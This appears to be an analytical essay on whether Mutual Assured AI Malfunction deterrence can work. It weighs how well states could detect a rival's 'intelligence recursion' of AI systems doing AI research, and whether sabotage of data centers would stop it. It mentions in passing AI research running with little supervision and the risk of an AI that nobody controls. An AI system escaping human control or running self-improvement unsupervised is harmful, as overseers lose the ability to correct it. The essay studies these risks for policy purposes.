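Hendrycks's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people, as in the software loop after full automation. A rival would have to notice it early enough to escalate step by step. Using the earlier figures, a rival that had only public evidence and took three months to confirm it would have eight months left for warnings, cyberattacks and negotiations, or six weeks if the dangerous capability emerged early.

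After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air on paper filters. Even so, some senior officials in Washington doubted that the American monopoly was over until they saw other intelligence. An essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point recounts this episode and predicts that nothing like those filters will reveal the first superintelligence or a self-improving loop.

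### Four ways to misjudge a rival

Jason Ross Arnold argues in an August 2025 AI Frontiers essay that states would often fail to observe each other well enough for MAIM to work.

Arnold first objects that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, as DeepSeek had unexpectedly shown, and satellites can't photograph them.

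Fast progress could also make deterrence harder, because a lab might make a breakthrough and start using it before a rival state clearly understood what had happened. A frightened government would then have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking without it. The lab's own government would know this, and might attack first to avoid being attacked.

Development is also spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on leading models, some with several sites, and more labs in allied countries. Chinese companies often publish their models, but their labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. China may therefore know more about American progress than the US knows about Chinese progress, which would make the US more likely to act on a guess.

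Spying can itself cause escalation. A spy who can measure a lab's progress can probably steal its methods too, and the lab's government can't tell which the spy intends to do. Governments might also spread false information to make their projects look less advanced.

### The cost of misreading a rival

Arnold gives an example of each possible error. In one, the US sees China stockpiling advanced chips, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotages the project, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. In the other, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

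| | The project is a bid for superintelligence | The project is an ordinary cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | A delay, at the risk of war | The risk of war for no gain, and a good reason for the victim to hide its next project |
| The rival waits | Possibly permanent domination, or an AI that nobody controls | No harm |

Suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping a real bid. The attacker risks retaliation whether or not the bid is real, so attacking makes sense only if:

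probability of a real bid × 0.5 > expected harm from the attack ÷ harm from losing the race

In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a spending boom raised the estimated probability of a takeoff to only 23%, while a lab's internal records raised it to 64%. A state that saw just the boom should attack only if it expected the consequences of attacking to be less than about 12% as bad as losing. For a state that saw the records, the limit would be 32%. These figures are illustrative. A rival is far more likely to see the boom than the records.

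In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine when states might go to war over AI. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, they find the risk is highest if leaders expect the first country with advanced AI to quickly gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI could become helps leaders prepare but could also persuade them to attack.

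*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on how large these dangers are. James Fearon doubts that AI would let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. Nobody could test such a strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its weapons from computer networks. If Fearon is right, missing a breakthrough would be much less dangerous than MAIM's supporters assume. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such a strike could cause a war even if the strike were impossible.

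Sarah Kreps thinks that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. A software loop could create both dangers, because progress would be fast and rivals still wouldn't know how far it had gone.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

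In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a state that can't see its rival's progress would be tempted to attack early under any policy. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. MAIM is supposed to make the race more predictable through gradual escalation, talks about red lines and eventually inspections.

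They also think states can see and reach the important projects. Intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. The leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most labs have weak security, and protecting them properly would take time and money away from research.

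The MIRI researcher David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time for sabotage. If sabotage at that stage turned out to be too late, states could use inspections to enforce a limit that applies earlier.

They also don't think a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks, and if talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show that a rival had gone too far.

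Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a determined state continued anyway, as critics say it would, MAIM could slow it down and steer it towards safer methods. The state would have to spend resources protecting its project. If it also refused to negotiate or allow inspections, rivals would have better evidence of its intentions before taking drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to develop inspection methods they would otherwise neglect.

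### Which objections does the reply meet?

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is convincing about some differences from nuclear deterrence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, objected that victims might not be able to identify an attacker or retaliate. MAIM doesn't depend on either, because sabotage delays a project even if nobody knows who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja are also right that a secret race would be dangerous without MAIM. But this doesn't help a government decide whether a particular data center is a threat.

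Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of how fast the recursion would proceed fits the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate, so the objection that there would never be time to respond seems too strong. But the 17 months begin inside the lab, and a rival might not know they have begun. Hendrycks and Khoja call the recursion a useful red line but don't explain how a foreign government would distinguish it from AI systems doing ordinary programming.

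*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies a circularity in using the threat of sabotage to make a rival accept inspections. A state can't tie the threat to a red line that it could monitor only through those inspections. It could instead threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI research until the rival let inspectors in, but MIRI thinks states would have reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja's promise of earlier red lines backed by inspections doesn't resolve the circularity.

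MIRI also expects a state to approach full automation in steps too small for any one of them to seem to justify an attack, which strategists call "salami slicing". This objection has since become stronger, because by August 2026 AI was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision. A rival that attacked then would have been attacking a company whose staff still closely supervised most of the work, but waiting for full automation would leave it little time.

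The reply is weakest on Arnold's other two objections. Today's large data centers make sabotage easier, but research can run at many smaller sites. While spying on AI labs may be normal, governments would have much more reason to fear it if the information collected could lead to an attack.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

A state that correctly identifies a dangerous project still has to stop it. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and AI chips are spread across different machines and companies. In the war games that *Refining MAIM* describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never halted AI development, though there were only a few games. A software loop should be especially hard to stop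 by sabotage because the lab could continue on any chips that survived.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds the threat to attack a rival's AI projects hard to believe, because neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side anxiously watching the other's AI projects for signs that they have crossed a threshold nobody can define.

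Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is somewhat more optimistic about MAIM and puts numbers on its main steps:

- There is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone developed superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
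- If both happened, there is about a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes that delay, so the chance of the delay should be about 42% on these figures. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the US also backs down.

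The first estimate depends partly on China noticing in time. Delaney thinks it probably would, because China has capable spies and American labs have poor security. China might miss a very fast takeoff, and a slow one might never give the US a decisive lead, so MAIM works best for a takeoff lasting months to years. If a hidden software loop halved the first estimate to 35%, the final probability would fall to about 13%.

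Better security would make rivals' estimates less reliable. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore want the US to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what US labs were doing. This has a serious drawback, because weak security would also help thieves copy the models and algorithms.

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that depend less on knowing exactly when a rival becomes dangerous. Mazarr wants the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends protecting AI infrastructure and preparing defenses against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI progress.

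Such preparations would be useful even if a government misjudged its rival, which is an advantage over MAIM. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the others. A software loop might leave defenders less time. These preparations could also make observation harder, since Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities while wanting the US to learn as much as possible about China's.

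### Could a rival draw a line that satellites can see?

MIRI suggests setting red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. The US and China could, for example, each threaten to sabotage any site with more than 2 GW of IT power, about twice that of the largest site today. Construction would usually give more than a year of warning, and the attacker would know where to strike. Even this limit would be a little imprecise, because a site estimated at 2 GW from its cooling equipment might use anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8 GW.

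The bigger problem is that the line would not cover any existing data center, and those may be enough to start a software loop. If software improved threefold a year, within eight months a 1 GW site could do work that takes 2 GW today. Better chips could raise the site's capacity further, and a developer could spread its research over several sites just below the line.

A lower line would cover more of this capacity, but some countries would already be over it. They would have to shut down working data centers or risk an attack, even though most of those data centers may serve ordinary customers. A lower line would therefore make Arnold's cloud-service mistake more likely.

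How much a red line against visible construction would achieve depends on whether a shortage of compute would slow software progress, which is unsettled. If experiments need ever more compute, sabotaging a construction site could delay the project. Otherwise, the red line would mostly stop ordinary growth.

Governments would also have to treat building a very large data center as a provocation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that states now see AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once leaders understand the danger, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the US government would then have to accept a foreign threat against the main investments of some of its largest companies.

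A rival could instead threaten any project that began hiding its work, such as by moving underground or suddenly shutting out foreign observers. This would cover some software research that a limit on size would miss, but not a lab that had always kept its work secret. It could also punish a country for protecting itself. Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as evidence of hostile intentions, while Mazarr recommends hiding and hardening AI facilities so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Satellite images of an underground data center under construction would look the same whether the country's intentions were hostile or defensive.
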